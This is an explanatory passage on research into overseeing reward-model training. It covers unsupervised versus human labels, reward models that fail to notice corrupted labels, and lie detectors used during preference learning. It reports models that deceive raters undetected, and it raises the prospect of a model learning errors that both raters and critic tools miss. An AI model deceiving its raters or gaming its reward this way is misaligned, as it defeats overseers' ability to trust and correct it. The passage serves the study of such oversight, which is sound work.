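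*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared two fully trained assistants, each trained with a different reward model. One reward model learned from human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production, and the other from labels that a model produced without human supervision. Each assistant was trained on 250,000 practice attempts. The two did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code, where the team suspected that the human labels were better.

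This shows that a large developer has the resources to train two assistants just to compare them. However, neither assistant learned from raters who had help, and another reward model did the final scoring. If that reward model missed some of the same flaws as the original raters, the comparison would not reveal them.

The missing experiment would also have to score the trained models, because the usual check on a reward model can miss bad labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found that corrupting between a sixth and a third of the labels halved the reward signal but hardly changed the reward model's standard accuracy. The study also secretly swapped people's stated preferences, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps, so asking raters to confirm their choices may not help much either.

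Developers could also give raters an automatic warning when a model seems to be lying. FAR.AI's *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* tests such a detector in training. Undetected deception fell from 34% for a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% for a 405-billion-parameter model. But when the training data differed from the data used to build the detector, it could flag too many honest answers for raters to review them all.

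A detector also has to recognise the relevant kind of error. Wen and colleagues tried one that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own models. Those models may have had no internal sign of lying, since nobody had trained them to write wrong answers on purpose.

A simpler experiment could answer part of the question. Researchers could take outputs from before and after training, like those in Wen's study, and have some raters judge them with critiques and others without. If the false acceptance rate rose less after training among raters with critiques, the critiques would have helped them catch some of the errors that training had favoured. But those models would have trained against a reward that imitated unaided raters. A model trained against assisted raters could learn to make mistakes that both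 the rater and the critic miss, and researchers would need the full experiment to measure how often it does.
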